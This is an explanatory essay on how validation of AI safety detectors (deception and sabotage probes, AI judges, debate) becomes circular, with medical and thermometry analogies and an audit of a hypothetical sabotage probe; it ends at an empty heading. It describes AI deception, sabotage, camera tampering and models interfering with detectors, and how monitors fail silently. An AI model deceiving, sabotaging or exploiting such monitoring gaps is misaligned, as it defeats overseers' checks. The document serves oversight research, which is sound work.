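# Circular Validation of AI Safety Detectors: How to Find and Remove Hidden Dependence on the Judgement They Replace

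## Safety detectors, their labels and how validation becomes circular

A safety detector is a method for deciding whether an AI system is doing something its developers would want to stop, such as lying to a user, sabotaging code or giving a wrong answer. It takes what the system writes, or its internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output), and returns a score that is higher when the behaviour is more likely. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes how developers could run a deception detector during safety tests, keep it running after release, or use it in training so that the model learns to deceive less.

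A detector only saves labour if a person could spot the lie by reading the transcript, but it matters much more when that person would see nothing wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, already make errors that people miss when they review the outputs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an extreme case in a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for the owner to follow, so the owner judges each plan by what the camera will show. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. The owner wants a detector for tampering but cannot supply the training examples, because the owner would often mislabel the cases that involve tampering.

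A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and sorts true statements from false ones. Researchers train some of these probes without labels, by searching for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its contradiction get opposite scores. Lie detectors are meant to flag cases where a model says something it believes to be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) compares three kinds of lie detector: an AI judge (a language model that grades another model's transcript), probes on activations, and a classifier that uses the probabilities a model gives to its answers.

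Other designs start from supervision known to be weak. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, with the aim of becoming more accurate than the supervisor. A reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and developers use its predictions to train another model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, who is a human or a weaker model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says the judge assesses the arguments and not the underlying task. Debate is one proposal for scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes scalable oversight as the attempt to evaluate and steer a capable system with far fewer resources than the system has. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier lab using such a protocol in production.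 The case for these protocols therefore rests on theory and experiments, so a flaw in how those experiments are scored matters a great deal.

### Labels and measures

An oracle is a source that people trust to judge the target behaviour correctly, such as an expert, an answer key or a stronger model, though it can be wrong. A reference label is the label against which someone scores a detector, and it can also be wrong.

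Developers use training labels to fit a detector, tuning labels to settle choices that training leaves open, such as the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm, and test labels to measure the performance they report. Tuning labels are easy to overlook because a detector that needs no training labels can still have a threshold chosen using an oracle's labels. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) report this kind of tuning openly in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. For some simple text-similarity measures, they tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that agreed best with human labels on the full test set. They present the result as an optimistic upper bound and rely on a second threshold that they chose on separate data.

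Test labels often come from a rule. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset in which a reply counts as a lie if the experimenters told the model to deceive and it then answered incorrectly about a statement it otherwise gets right. The rule works because the experimenters know the right answers and gave the instruction themselves. Neither condition holds when a model deceives unprompted about something nobody can check, which is one reason deception is hard to label.

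Most of the usual measures come from medicine, and *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) defines them for patients. For transcripts, sensitivity is the share of deceptive transcripts that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of honest ones that it does not flag. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged transcripts that are deceptive. Accuracy is a poor guide when the behaviour is rare. If one transcript in a thousand is deceptive, a detector that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate.

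Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common the behaviour is in the sample. Kohn and colleagues discuss a study of spinal abscesses whose investigators selected two patients with spine pain but no abscess for every patient with an abscess. The study reported a precision of 83.3% for a set of symptoms, but that figure holds only in a clinic where a third of such patients have an abscess. Similarly, many detector test sets are built so that half the examples are deceptive, and precision measured on them holds only where deception is equally common.

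AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest replies score 0.6 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Computing these measures requires reference labels that stand in for the truth. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) distinguishes a model's accuracy against the true answer, which nobody observes, from its agreement with human labels, which anyone can count. It points out that treating the human labels as the truth assumes that people are better than any model trained on those labels. Laboratory medicine has a convention for cases where no trustworthy reference exists. *The American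 Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC Laboratory Medicine Best Practices initiative* (2024) prefers the terms "positive and negative agreement" to sensitivity and specificity in such cases. The AI literature would be easier to read if it used these terms too.

### What makes a validation circular

Circular validation means testing a detector in a way that needs the trusted judgement its makers claim it can do without. Whether a validation is circular therefore depends on the claim. Suppose the makers claim that a detector recognises lies in a set of target cases for which no trusted labels exist. The validation is circular if they used trusted labels for those cases, or for cases standing in for them, to train, tune or select the detector. The score then describes a detector that nobody could have built where it is needed. The validation is also circular if the test labels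 for the target cases come from a source that cannot judge those cases. The score is then correct only if the source could judge those cases after all, in which case there was little need for the detector.

Using trusted labels only to grade a finished detector is fine. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) grade label-free methods on tasks with known answers, including school maths problems, and state that real tasks beyond human ability would not come with such answers. Grades on maths problems support claims about maths problems. Whether they carry over to other tasks is a fair but separate question.

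The crudest form of circular validation is what medicine calls incorporation bias, in which the result of a test helps to decide who counts as sick. Kohn and colleagues describe a heart-failure study in which two cardiologists supplied the reference diagnosis. The cardiologists did not know the result of the blood test under study, but they saw each patient's chest x-ray. The study then reported that an enlarged heart on the x-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure, which shows only that the cardiologists had given it a lot of weight. An AI judge's score would be inflated in the same way if the judge helped to label its own test set. Validation can also be circular when the detector's output has no influence on the labels, if the detector and the labeller make the same mistakes on the same cases. This is called shared error.

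People can find ordinary label errors, even when there are many, by checking the labels again, whereas a second look does not help in circular validation because the second reader has the same blind spot as the first. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.1% of the validation labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, are wrong. The share is 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one test got wrong, so noise can be concentrated in the cases that look hardest. People still found these errors by looking at the photographs again. A second look can also catch errors that all lean one way. Valjakka and colleagues found automated labellers that marked correct answers as false because the answers contained true details missing from a short answer key. Human annotators could sort those out, and two of them working independently agreed closely.

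Leakage means that test labels influenced how the detector was built. In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of methods for spotting unusual graphs, one detector has an average AUROC of 76.1 out of 100 when the experimenter uses test labels to choose which version to report, and 71.1 when the experimenter uses only normal validation examples. The standard fix is to tune on one labelled set and test on another. This removes the leak, but a pipeline with clean splits can still be circular if the detector is claimed to need no trusted labels, because tuning used them.

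Some detectors generalise badly. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes how a truth probe trained on bare factual statements can struggle when they appear in a chat. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on an easy task with known answers and tested it on computer commands, some of them malicious. Its AUROC was 0.87 on a large model and 0.67 on a smaller one. The experimenters could discover this disappointing performance because they knew which commands were malicious. If their labels had come from someone who missed the same commands as the probe, the score would have looked fine. Canavan and colleagues worry about such silent failures, in which nobody learns that a method is inadequate until it fails badly in use.

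### A worked example

Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, 60 blatantly and 40 subtly. The oracle catches all the blatant cases, misses all the subtle ones and raises no false alarms, so the reference labels mark 60 transcripts as deceptive and 940 as honest.

We can score three detectors against these labels. The first copies the oracle exactly. The second is better, flagging the 60 blatant cases and 20 of the subtle ones. The third is perfect and flags all 100.

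| Detector | Sensitivity, measured (true) | Precision, measured (true) | AUROC, measured (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the oracle | 100% (60%) | 100% (100%) | 1.00 (0.80) |
| Better detector | 100% (80%) | 75% (100%) | 0.99 (0.90) |
| Perfect detector | 100% (100%) | 60% (100%) | 0.98 (1.00) |

The copy flags all 60 transcripts labelled deceptive, so its measured sensitivity is 100%, though it misses 40 of the 100 that are actually deceptive. The better detector catches 20 of those 40, but they are labelled "honest" and count as false alarms, so its measured precision is 60 out of 80. On both measured precision and measured AUROC, the copy ranks first and the perfect detector last. Measured sensitivity doesn't separate the three detectors, because it is 100% for all of them.

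It also cannot distinguish an improvement from a defect. A fourth detector might flag the 60 blatant cases and 20 honest transcripts chosen at random. Its measured scores would match the better detector's in every column, but its true precision would be 75% and its true sensitivity 60%. No amount of extra data labelled by the same oracle would distinguish the two detectors.

Xu and colleagues prove that a model's agreement with human labels is a lower bound on its real accuracy if, on the cases where the labels are wrong, the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong answer. The copy breaks this condition completely because it repeats every error in the labels. It agrees with the labels on all 1,000 transcripts but is right on only 960.

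The example is artificial, with its sharp line between blatant and subtle, but doctors have met close relatives of it. Kohn and colleagues report a whooping cough study in which 27 patients had the disease. Bacterial culture, the traditional reference, found 8 of them, and a newer genetic test found 10. Measured against culture, the genetic test caught 5 of 8 cases, a sensitivity of 62.5%, when the truth was 10 of 27, or 37%. The other five patients it had correctly identified counted as false alarms. (The calculation assumes that neither test ever flags a healthy patient, for which the study had reasonable evidence.)

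Limmathurotsakul, Jamsen and colleagues (2010), in *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, studied another bacterial infection, melioidosis, in 320 patients in Thailand, and their numbers are close to the invented ones. They estimate that culture finds about 60% of cases. When they scored an antibody test against culture, its precision was 64.5%, which made it look useless in the clinic. When they used a statistical model that does not assume culture catches every case, the estimate rose to 98.3%. The second figure depends on the model's assumptions, but it has some outside support. The model's estimate of the share of patients infected was 61.6%, compared with 37.2% found by culture alone, and it fell within the range of 47.8% to 73.7% from a separate grading based on scans, treatment and the course of each illness.

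In both medical cases, the flawed reference distorted the evaluation of a finished test. Flawed labels can distort an AI detector earlier, because developers use the same labels to train it and to choose between versions. A team that keeps whichever version scores best will keep the one that copies the judgement behind the labels, including its mistakes. Christiano and colleagues describe the same problem in training. They contrast a "direct translator", a model that reports what the AI system knows, with a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would say after watching the footage. If the person makes no mistakes on the training cases, both models fit the labels equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer the translator. If the labels contain even one human mistake, the simulator fits them better because it reproduces that mistake.

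## Auditing a pipeline for hidden use of trusted judgement

An audit starts with the claim, since whether the validation is circular depends on it. Medical reviewers also start with the claim, and many use a checklist called QUADAS-2 to assess studies of diagnostic tests. The first step in its background document, *QUADAS-2* (2022), is to write down the patients, the test, the reference standard and the condition the test should find, since accuracy can depend on where in the diagnostic process doctors use the test. According to the University of Bristol, QUADAS-3, the version published in February 2026, adds a step in which reviewers describe the ideal trial for their question before they judge any real one.

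The makers of an AI detector can write down which cases it is meant for, who could label those cases correctly today, and how much the labelling would cost.

### Writing down the claim

A substitute claim is that the detector can match an existing oracle's judgements with less time or effort. Suppose a company's security engineers can find sabotage in any program if they have a day to read it. A probe that takes a second would be useful even if it were only as accurate as the engineers. The company can use the engineers' labels at every stage, provided that it doesn't train or tune the probe on the transcripts used for the final score.

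An extension claim is that the detector works on hard cases although the oracle is reliable only on easy ones. For example, the engineers might be able to check a 50-line script but not a 100,000-line system. The team may use the engineers' labels for scripts in training and tuning, but it may not use anyone's labels for the large systems. Canavan and colleagues set strict rules of this sort for their experiments. A method may learn from labelled easy examples and unlabelled hard ones. During training it gets no information about what share of the hard examples are true, which other features stand out in them, or whether each one has a true answer at all. By this standard, a team that knows half its transcripts contain sabotage has already learned something from an oracle.

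A no-oracle claim is that the detector works without trusted labels for either easy or hard cases. Under this claim, developers can use trusted labels to grade the detector on other tasks, but not to build it.

| Claim | Trusted labels in training | Trusted labels in tuning and selection | Trusted labels in grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Yes | Yes | Yes, on target cases kept apart from the rest |
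| Extension | Easy cases only | Easy cases only | Yes, on hard cases with known answers that stand in for the target |
| No-oracle | None | None | Yes, on stand-in tasks only |

Teams can easily claim more than their method supports. If a team chooses which layer to probe by measuring accuracy on maths problems with an answer key, and then runs the probe on code, it is making an extension claim, even if it calls the probe unsupervised. That is acceptable if the team describes the claim correctly, and extension would be very useful if it worked.

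### Where trusted judgement enters

The auditor should next list every point in the pipeline where trusted judgement could have got in. For each step, they should ask whether the team could have taken it if the labels had never existed, not just whether the training code read any labels.

Training labels are usually the easiest source of trusted judgement to find, because they are stored in a file. They can also enter through a component that someone else built. Chat models have usually learned from people's ratings of their answers, so a probe on a chat model's activations may pick up traces of those ratings. Canavan and colleagues avoid this by using models that have only been pretrained to predict text.

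Trusted judgement can also enter a pipeline through tuning. Someone has to choose which layer of the model a probe reads, which end of its scale means "true", how to word the prompt, where to put the threshold and when to stop training. Canavan and colleagues use an answer key to choose the layer and, for probes trained without labels, which end means "true". This does little harm in their case because their main finding is that the methods do badly, even with this help. Using an answer key in the same way would weaken a paper that reported a success.

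QUADAS-2 includes a question on whether the investigators fixed the threshold in advance, because a threshold tuned to the patients in one study is likely to do worse on new patients. A threshold that a team set last year from the engineers' labels would pass that check, but a team without engineers could not have set it.

Filtering and balancing are easy to miss as uses of trusted judgement because they look like routine data preparation. Canavan and colleagues filtered a collection of maths solutions so that each question had one correct and one incorrect solution, which requires an answer key. They also varied the balance in separate runs. Two kinds of probe trained without labels did clearly worse when every training solution was correct, but about as well or better when every one was incorrect. In tests on computer commands where 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only a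 probe trained on a separate easy task had an AUROC above 0.75. Sabotage is presumably rare in real transcripts, so a balanced training set could give a team an advantage in testing that it would not have in use.

Dropping unclear cases also takes judgement, and it can make a detector look more accurate than it is. The QUADAS-2 background document cites a review of an antibody test for rheumatoid arthritis, in which studies that enrolled patients with confirmed diagnoses reported higher sensitivity than studies that included suspected cases. An AI team makes the same mistake when it discards the transcripts on which its annotators disagreed, since a detector would probably be most useful on those.

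Scoring raises a different problem, which is where the test labels come from. The University of Bristol's *QUADAS-2* page lists two questions about bias in the reference standard. One is whether the standard is likely to classify the condition correctly. A team making an extension or no-oracle claim has already accepted that the answer is no for the target cases. The other is whether the people applying the standard were unaware of the test's result.

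A detector's output can also affect how carefully people label each case. In a study of a blood test for clots in the lungs, doctors scanned the lungs of patients who tested positive but simply tracked the health of those who tested negative. This follow-up can miss some clots, so some of the test's misses were counted as correct negatives, which made both sensitivity and specificity look too high. The same bias would arise if engineers spent an hour checking each transcript that a probe flagged and a minute on each of the others.

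Repeated development is harder to trace, because it may leave nothing in the final code. Suppose a team tries 40 versions of a detector on 50 transcripts with sabotage and 50 without, and all 40 are no better than chance. The AUROC of such a detector on a set this size varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.058. The best of the 40 will score about 0.63 on average if the versions are independent, and less if they resemble each other. A sealed test on new transcripts would show that the winner is no better than chance. But if some versions really were better than others, the winner would pass the sealed test even though the team had needed an oracle to find it.

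### When detector and labels share a source

The last way trusted judgement can enter is through a source shared by the detector and the labels. The clearest example is incorporation bias, the error in the heart-failure study where cardiologists used chest x-rays to make the reference diagnosis. Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues (2003) distinguish it from merely knowing a test's result in *The development of QUADAS*, which introduced the original checklist. If doctors diagnose multiple sclerosis from a combination of follow-up, a spinal fluid test and an MRI scan, a study of MRI that uses this diagnosis as its reference has incorporation bias. If the reference is follow-up alone, the study doesn't have incorporation bias, but doctors who have seen the scan may still be influenced by it.

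An AI judge can influence the reference labels in two ways, and each has a different remedy. The judge may be part of the labelling rule, as when a transcript counts as sabotage if the program fails its tests, an engineer objects or the judge gives it a high score. Any detector trained to imitate the judge will then agree with the labels too often, so the team has to remove the judge from the rule and label the transcripts again. If an engineer instead makes the decision alone but sees the judge's score first, the team only has to hide the score.

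The size of the bias varies widely. Karch, Koch and colleagues (2016), in *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies*, simulated it for Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a brain disorder. Doctors diagnose living patients by a rule that requires rapid dementia, certain symptoms and a positive result on at least one of three tests, one of which detects a protein called 14-3-3. Across 378 scenarios, scoring the protein test against this rule overstated the test's specificity by up to 20 percentage points. It overstated sensitivity in more than three quarters of the scenarios but sometimes understated it. In the scenario Karch and colleagues consider most realistic, both figures were about 5 points too high.

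An autopsy gives a diagnosis that doesn't depend on the protein test, but scoring the test only on patients who had an autopsy gave a worse estimate of specificity. In the simulation's realistic scenario, 4,500 of 5,000 patients do not have the disease. The test correctly clears 3,150 of them, a specificity of 70%, and raises 1,350 false alarms. The simulation assumes doctors order autopsies most often when the test and the rule disagree. Autopsies therefore cover 650 of the correct negatives and 730 of the false alarms, and the measured specificity is 650 out of 1,380, or 47%.

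Engineers would create the same distortion if they investigated only the transcripts on which a detector and the ordinary reviewers disagreed. Whiting and colleagues point out that choosing patients at random should, in theory, leave the measured performance unchanged. A team that can do only 100 thorough investigations should therefore choose the transcripts at random, or at least record each transcript's chance of selection so that the team can correct for uneven selection.

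The medical checklists need another question before AI auditors can rely on them. The original QUADAS has a question about incorporation, but QUADAS-2 does not; its closest question is about whether people knew the test's result. Neither has a question specifically about errors that a test and a reference share without any contact between them. The QUADAS-2 background document calls it essential to adapt the questions to each review, so auditors could add one about whether the detector and the labeller might make the same mistakes for the same reason. Shared training data, shared instructions or reliance on the same AI-written summary would each be a reason to suspect this.

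### Testing the suspected points

An auditor can often find out how much a suspected step matters, most simply by removing the labels and running the pipeline again. If a team says that its code uses no labels, the auditor can shuffle the label file and rebuild the detector from the raw data with the same random seed. If the detector changes at all, the code used the labels somewhere. This test covers only what the code does, so it cannot detect a choice that a researcher made earlier after looking at a score, or a filter that someone applied before saving the data.

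For those steps, the auditor has to replace the choice with one that requires no labels. The team could read the middle layer, use the first prompt written and stop training after a fixed number of steps. It could also report the full range of scores across layers and prompts. The fall from the published score to the new one estimates how much the labels raised the score. The study of unusual graphs found a five-point fall when the experimenter stopped using test labels to choose a version, and Canavan and colleagues' runs with unbalanced data apply the same idea to balancing. The auditor also has to check whether the replacement rule itself depends on labels. If the team reads the middle layer because earlier papers found that middle layers work best, the choice still depends on the labels used in those papers.

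Another test is to replace the labels with ones from an independent source. Two people with the same training who read the same transcript are not very independent. A record of the runs in which experimenters told the model to commit sabotage is better, because it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to spot sabotage. Medicine has precedents for this, such as Karch and colleagues' comparison of the diagnostic rule with autopsy.

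The cases where the two sources disagree are the most informative. Suppose experimenters planted sabotage in 100 runs and reviewers caught it in 60. The probe flags 55 of those 60 but only 4 of the 40 the reviewers missed, and it flags 10% of honest runs. On sabotage that reviewers miss, it does no better than an alarm that goes off at random 10% of the time. The auditor can therefore reject the claim that the probe catches such sabotage without knowing whether the probe learned to copy the reviewers or those cases are hard for both.

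The auditor can also insert known errors into the reference and see whether the score changes. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, did this for KR-20, a statistic that describes how consistently the items on a checklist rank a set of answers. Computing KR-20 takes no answer key, so a team might use it to measure an AI judge's reliability. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge short answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong, but KR-20 barely differed between the judge's verdicts (0.522) and the correct ones (0.523).

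When Zhu inserted random errors into the correct verdicts at the judge's own error rates, KR-20 fell to 0.470 on average. Random errors therefore lowered the statistic, but the judge's real errors, which clustered in particular questions and answers, barely changed it. Zhu acknowledges that this is partly a coincidence, and the sample is too small to rule out a modest difference. The result is still a good reason to insert errors that follow the pattern the auditor fears. For a sabotage detector, the auditor could relabel as honest every case that uses one technique, such as a weakened password check, and then rebuild the detector from the corrupted labels. If the detector's score stays high against the corrupted labels but falls against the correct ones, a real team with that blind spot would not have noticed the problem. Zhu's experiment supports the general method, but the case for this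 version rests on reasoning.

A few checks need no trusted labels, but they test very little. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges pairs of identical answers, so any preference was a mistake. Under strict instructions, one judge had no preference in any of 102 such pairs, but when the answers differed, it picked the better one only 58.8% of the time, with ties counted as misses. Usami and colleagues needed the benchmark's labels to discover this. An average over many kinds of task can also hide a failure. Another judge passed both of the paper's tests on a set of 485 items, but on the part that tested precise instruction-following, it chose the labelled answer in only 58 of 154 cases under the strict instructions.

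### An audit of a sabotage probe

A hypothetical probe reads a coding agent's activations and scores each transcript for sabotage. Its makers say it needs no labels and catches sabotage that reviewers miss. This is a no-oracle claim, so the pipeline should use no trusted labels before grading.

| Entry point | What the team did | Possible without labels? | Test | Basis for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
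| Training | Searched for a direction that gives "this code is safe" and "this code is unsafe" opposite scores | Yes | Shuffle the labels and rebuild | Reasoning |
| Layer and sign | Kept the best AUROC on 200 reviewed transcripts | No | Fix the layer in advance and report both signs | Precedent for removing label-based selection, in the study of unusual graphs |
| Threshold | Allowed 1% false alarms on transcripts that reviewers had cleared | No | Flag a fixed share of all transcripts instead | Reasoning |
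| Filtering and balancing | Dropped disputed transcripts and made half the rest sabotage | No | Restore the disputed cases and train at the natural rate | Precedent for balancing in Canavan and colleagues; medical precedent for exclusions |
| Scoring | Used reviewers' labels, with more time spent on flagged transcripts | No, because reviewers miss the target cases | Score against planted sabotage; give a random sample equal scrutiny | Medical precedent for an independent reference in Karch and colleagues |
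| Development | Tried 40 versions on the same transcripts | No | Score the final version once on new transcripts | Standard practice, and the calculation for 40 worthless versions |
| Common source | Gave reviewers a summary written by the agent itself | Unclear | Relabel a random sample without the summary; relabel one technique as honest and rebuild | Medical precedent for blinding; partial precedent for inserted errors in Zhu |

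The training step didn't use reviewers, and the team would probably describe it first, but nearly everything after it did. The team could drop the no-oracle claim and say that the probe needs a few hundred reviewed transcripts and may extend to cases that reviewers find hard. It would then have to show that the reviewers could judge those transcripts correctly, and it would still need better evidence for the hard cases.

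The QUADAS-2 background document warns against a summary quality score, and the warning applies to this table because the entry points do different kinds of damage. A threshold chosen with labels has no effect on AUROC, while reviewers who miss the target cases can make the whole score uninformative, even if every other answer is "yes". It also helps to have two people fill in the table separately, as the same document recommends when reviewers pilot the medical version, because people will sometimes disagree even on questions that sound factual, such as "Could the team have done this without labels?"

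### Thermometers without a trusted thermometer

One might object that the audit sets an impossible standard, because all measurement starts from somebody's trusted judgement. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang studied how scientists dealt with this problem when measuring temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on his book of that name, explains that nobody can observe temperature directly as a number, so people infer it from, for example, the height of a column of mercury. The inference needs a law that connects height to temperature, and testing that law would take a thermometer already known to be right. The choice of liquid made a large difference, since thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water, all set to agree at 0 and 100 °C, could read 50, 44 and 26 respectively in the same conditions.

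In work published in 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to create cases with known answers. He reasoned that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should mix to a temperature exactly halfway between the two. On a scale that put boiling at 80 degrees, the halfway point was 40. A mercury thermometer came closest, reading 38.6, while an alcohol one read 33.7. But the calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which nobody could check without a good thermometer. John Dalton considered this assumption unsettled and thought such mixtures were of little use until someone settled it.

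In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found a better test that didn't require knowing the true temperature. If a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer showed 350 °C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5 °C and another, made from a different glass, read 354 °C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340 °C. Regnault did use a mercury thermometer inside his apparatus to correct for the air in some thin tubes. Chang defends this, partly because the correction was small and partly because the test was whether the final readings agreed.

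Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast's introduction to an interview with him describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct that position. Chang and Barwich (2015) argue in *Sensory Measurements* that all measurement works this way, including tests of people's sense of smell.

So the objection is right that starting from flawed judgement is not a fault in itself, and the audit permits it under an extension claim. Chang's history gives much less support to a team that says it had no starting point. It also suggests a simple test for AI detectors. A team can train the same probe several times, varying the random seed, the half of the data used and the wording of the prompt, and compare the verdicts on the same transcripts. If the copies disagree, the team can tell that at least one of them is wrong without labelling those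 transcripts.

Passing this test would mean less for a probe than it did for the air thermometer. Canavan and colleagues tested how well a range of methods could identify which of a set of political statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods produced answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, so the property the methods had in common was the wrong one. The NYU notes point out a similar gap in Regnault's test. Several types of thermometer could each have been self-consistent while disagreeing with one another, and the test could not then have decided between them.

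The analogy is also weakest where safety detectors matter most. Regnault checked his thermometers only up to about 340 °C. The potter Josiah Wedgwood tried to measure much higher temperatures by the contraction of clay, and Chang judges that the standards of Wedgwood's critics were as poorly established as Wedgwood's own. According to the NYU notes on that episode, "Their main strength was in their agreement with each other." Detectors that agree about sabotage no person can recognise would be in much the same position.

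Regnault's test also assumes that a real property has only one value in a given situation. This is easy to accept for temperature. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* contrasts temperature with quality of life, whose meaning people cannot standardise. Deception probably falls between the two. People can agree on a rule for planted sabotage, but they may never agree whether a summary that leaves out an awkward fact is deceptive.

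AI detectors are harder to validate than thermometers for two further reasons. First, a model's behaviour may change if developers train it against a detector, whereas the boiling point of water does not depend on which thermometer is used. Canavan and colleagues mention that AI systems might deliberately interfere with such methods, but do not study the problem. Second, scientists had time to correct mistakes in thermometry. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* recounts Chang's view that Regnault never reached a final proof, and that scientists had to use trained judgement to decide when the agreement was good enough to build on. Later measurements would reveal their mistakes, but there may be no later measurement to correct a safety detector that fails silently.

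## Calculating how a flawed reference distorts a detector's score

A team that doubts its reference labels can calculate how far they distort a detector's score if it can roughly estimate the labels' error rates. It also has to make an assumption about whether the detector and the reference are wrong on the same cases, and this assumption can affect the result more than any of the estimates.

### Apparent sensitivity

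*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) distinguishes a test's true sensitivity from its "apparent" sensitivity, the share of cases labelled positive by the reference that the test also flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, and the reference has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It labels as deceptive 80 of the 100 deceptive transcripts and 45 of the 900 honest ones, or 125 in all. More than a third of those 125 labels are wrong, despite the reference's high specificity, because honest transcripts outnumber deceptive ones nine to one.

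The detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Suppose first that its errors are independent of the reference's, so that it is equally likely to miss a deceptive transcript whether or not the reference caught it, and equally likely to flag an honest one whether or not the reference flagged it. The detector then flags 72 of the 80 deceptive transcripts that the reference caught and about 2 of the 45 honest ones that the reference wrongly flagged. It therefore flags about 74 of the reference's 125 positives, which gives an apparent sensitivity of 0.59 instead of the true 0.90.

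In general, let π be the share of cases that are deceptive, s and c the detector's sensitivity and specificity, and S and C the reference's. With independent errors:

apparent sensitivity = [π s S + (1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − C)] / [π S + (1 − π)(1 − C)]

The numerator is the share of all transcripts that both flag, and the denominator is the share that the reference flags.

Shared errors raise the numerator of the apparent sensitivity but don't change the denominator. The extra overlap among deceptive transcripts is the covariance of the two verdicts. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, give its upper limit as the smaller of the two sensitivities minus their product, which here is 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08. The same calculation for false alarms gives 0.05 − 0.0025 = 0.0475. At both limits, the detector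 flags all 125 transcripts that the reference flagged, 80 deceptive and 45 honest, so its apparent sensitivity is 1.00. The apparent sensitivity is 0.80 with half the maximum extra overlap and 0.90 with about three quarters, which matches the true sensitivity only by coincidence.

The apparent figure also changes with the share of transcripts that are deceptive:

| Share deceptive | Apparent sensitivity, independent errors | Apparent sensitivity, maximum overlap | True sensitivity |
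|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, points out that sensitivity is guaranteed to be independent of how common the condition is only when the reference is perfect. Textbooks recommend sensitivity partly because of this independence. With a flawed reference, a team that moves from a balanced test set to realistic transcripts could see its detector's measured sensitivity fall sharply even though the detector works as well as before.

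Foody also simulates a classifier that is no better than a coin toss, scored against a reference that is right 70% of the time and wrong only on cases the classifier also gets wrong. If half the cases are positive, the classifier's apparent sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80. Errors that only partly overlap can also inflate the score. In a constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test with a true sensitivity of 80% appears to have a sensitivity of 96% when its results for sick patients have a correlation of 0.4 with the reference's.

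This has made real tests look more accurate than they are. The COVID-19 antigen test that Obradović studied missed 15.4% of the infections found by PCR, the laboratory test used as the reference. PCR also misses infections, often because the swab picked up no virus, and then the antigen test can't detect the infection either. If PCR catches 90% of infections and raises no false alarms, the same data imply that the antigen test misses between 20% and 23.9% of all infections.

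A flawed reference can also put detectors in the wrong order, as in the earlier worked example, where the perfect detector came last. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a general version of this for yes-or-no classification in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If every detector in a group is right wherever the reference is right, scoring them against the reference reverses their true order of accuracy.

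Suppose the team somehow knows the reference's sensitivity and specificity exactly. If the reference's errors are independent of the detector's, the team can solve for the detector's true figures. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reviews three classical methods for doing this. When errors in the example are independent, these methods recover the true value, 0.90. If the errors overlap by only a tenth of the maximum, the same algebra returns 0.97. At full overlap it returns 1.58, which the team can at least recognise as wrong because it exceeds 1.

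Obradović derives the range of true values that fit the data when nobody assumes anything about the overlap. In the independent example, the detector and the reference both flag 74 transcripts. At worst, those include all 45 of the reference's false alarms, so only 29 are deceptive, and the detector catches none of the 20 deceptive transcripts that the reference missed. At best, all 74 are deceptive and the detector also catches those 20. The true sensitivity could therefore be anywhere between 0.29 and 0.94, and more transcripts would not narrow the range. This calculation already assumes that the team knows the reference's error rates, which it would normally learn by testing the reference against a better one. Obradović acknowledges this regress and suggests that doctors can escape it through autopsies, biopsies and responses to treatment.

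### Correcting a judge's reported rate

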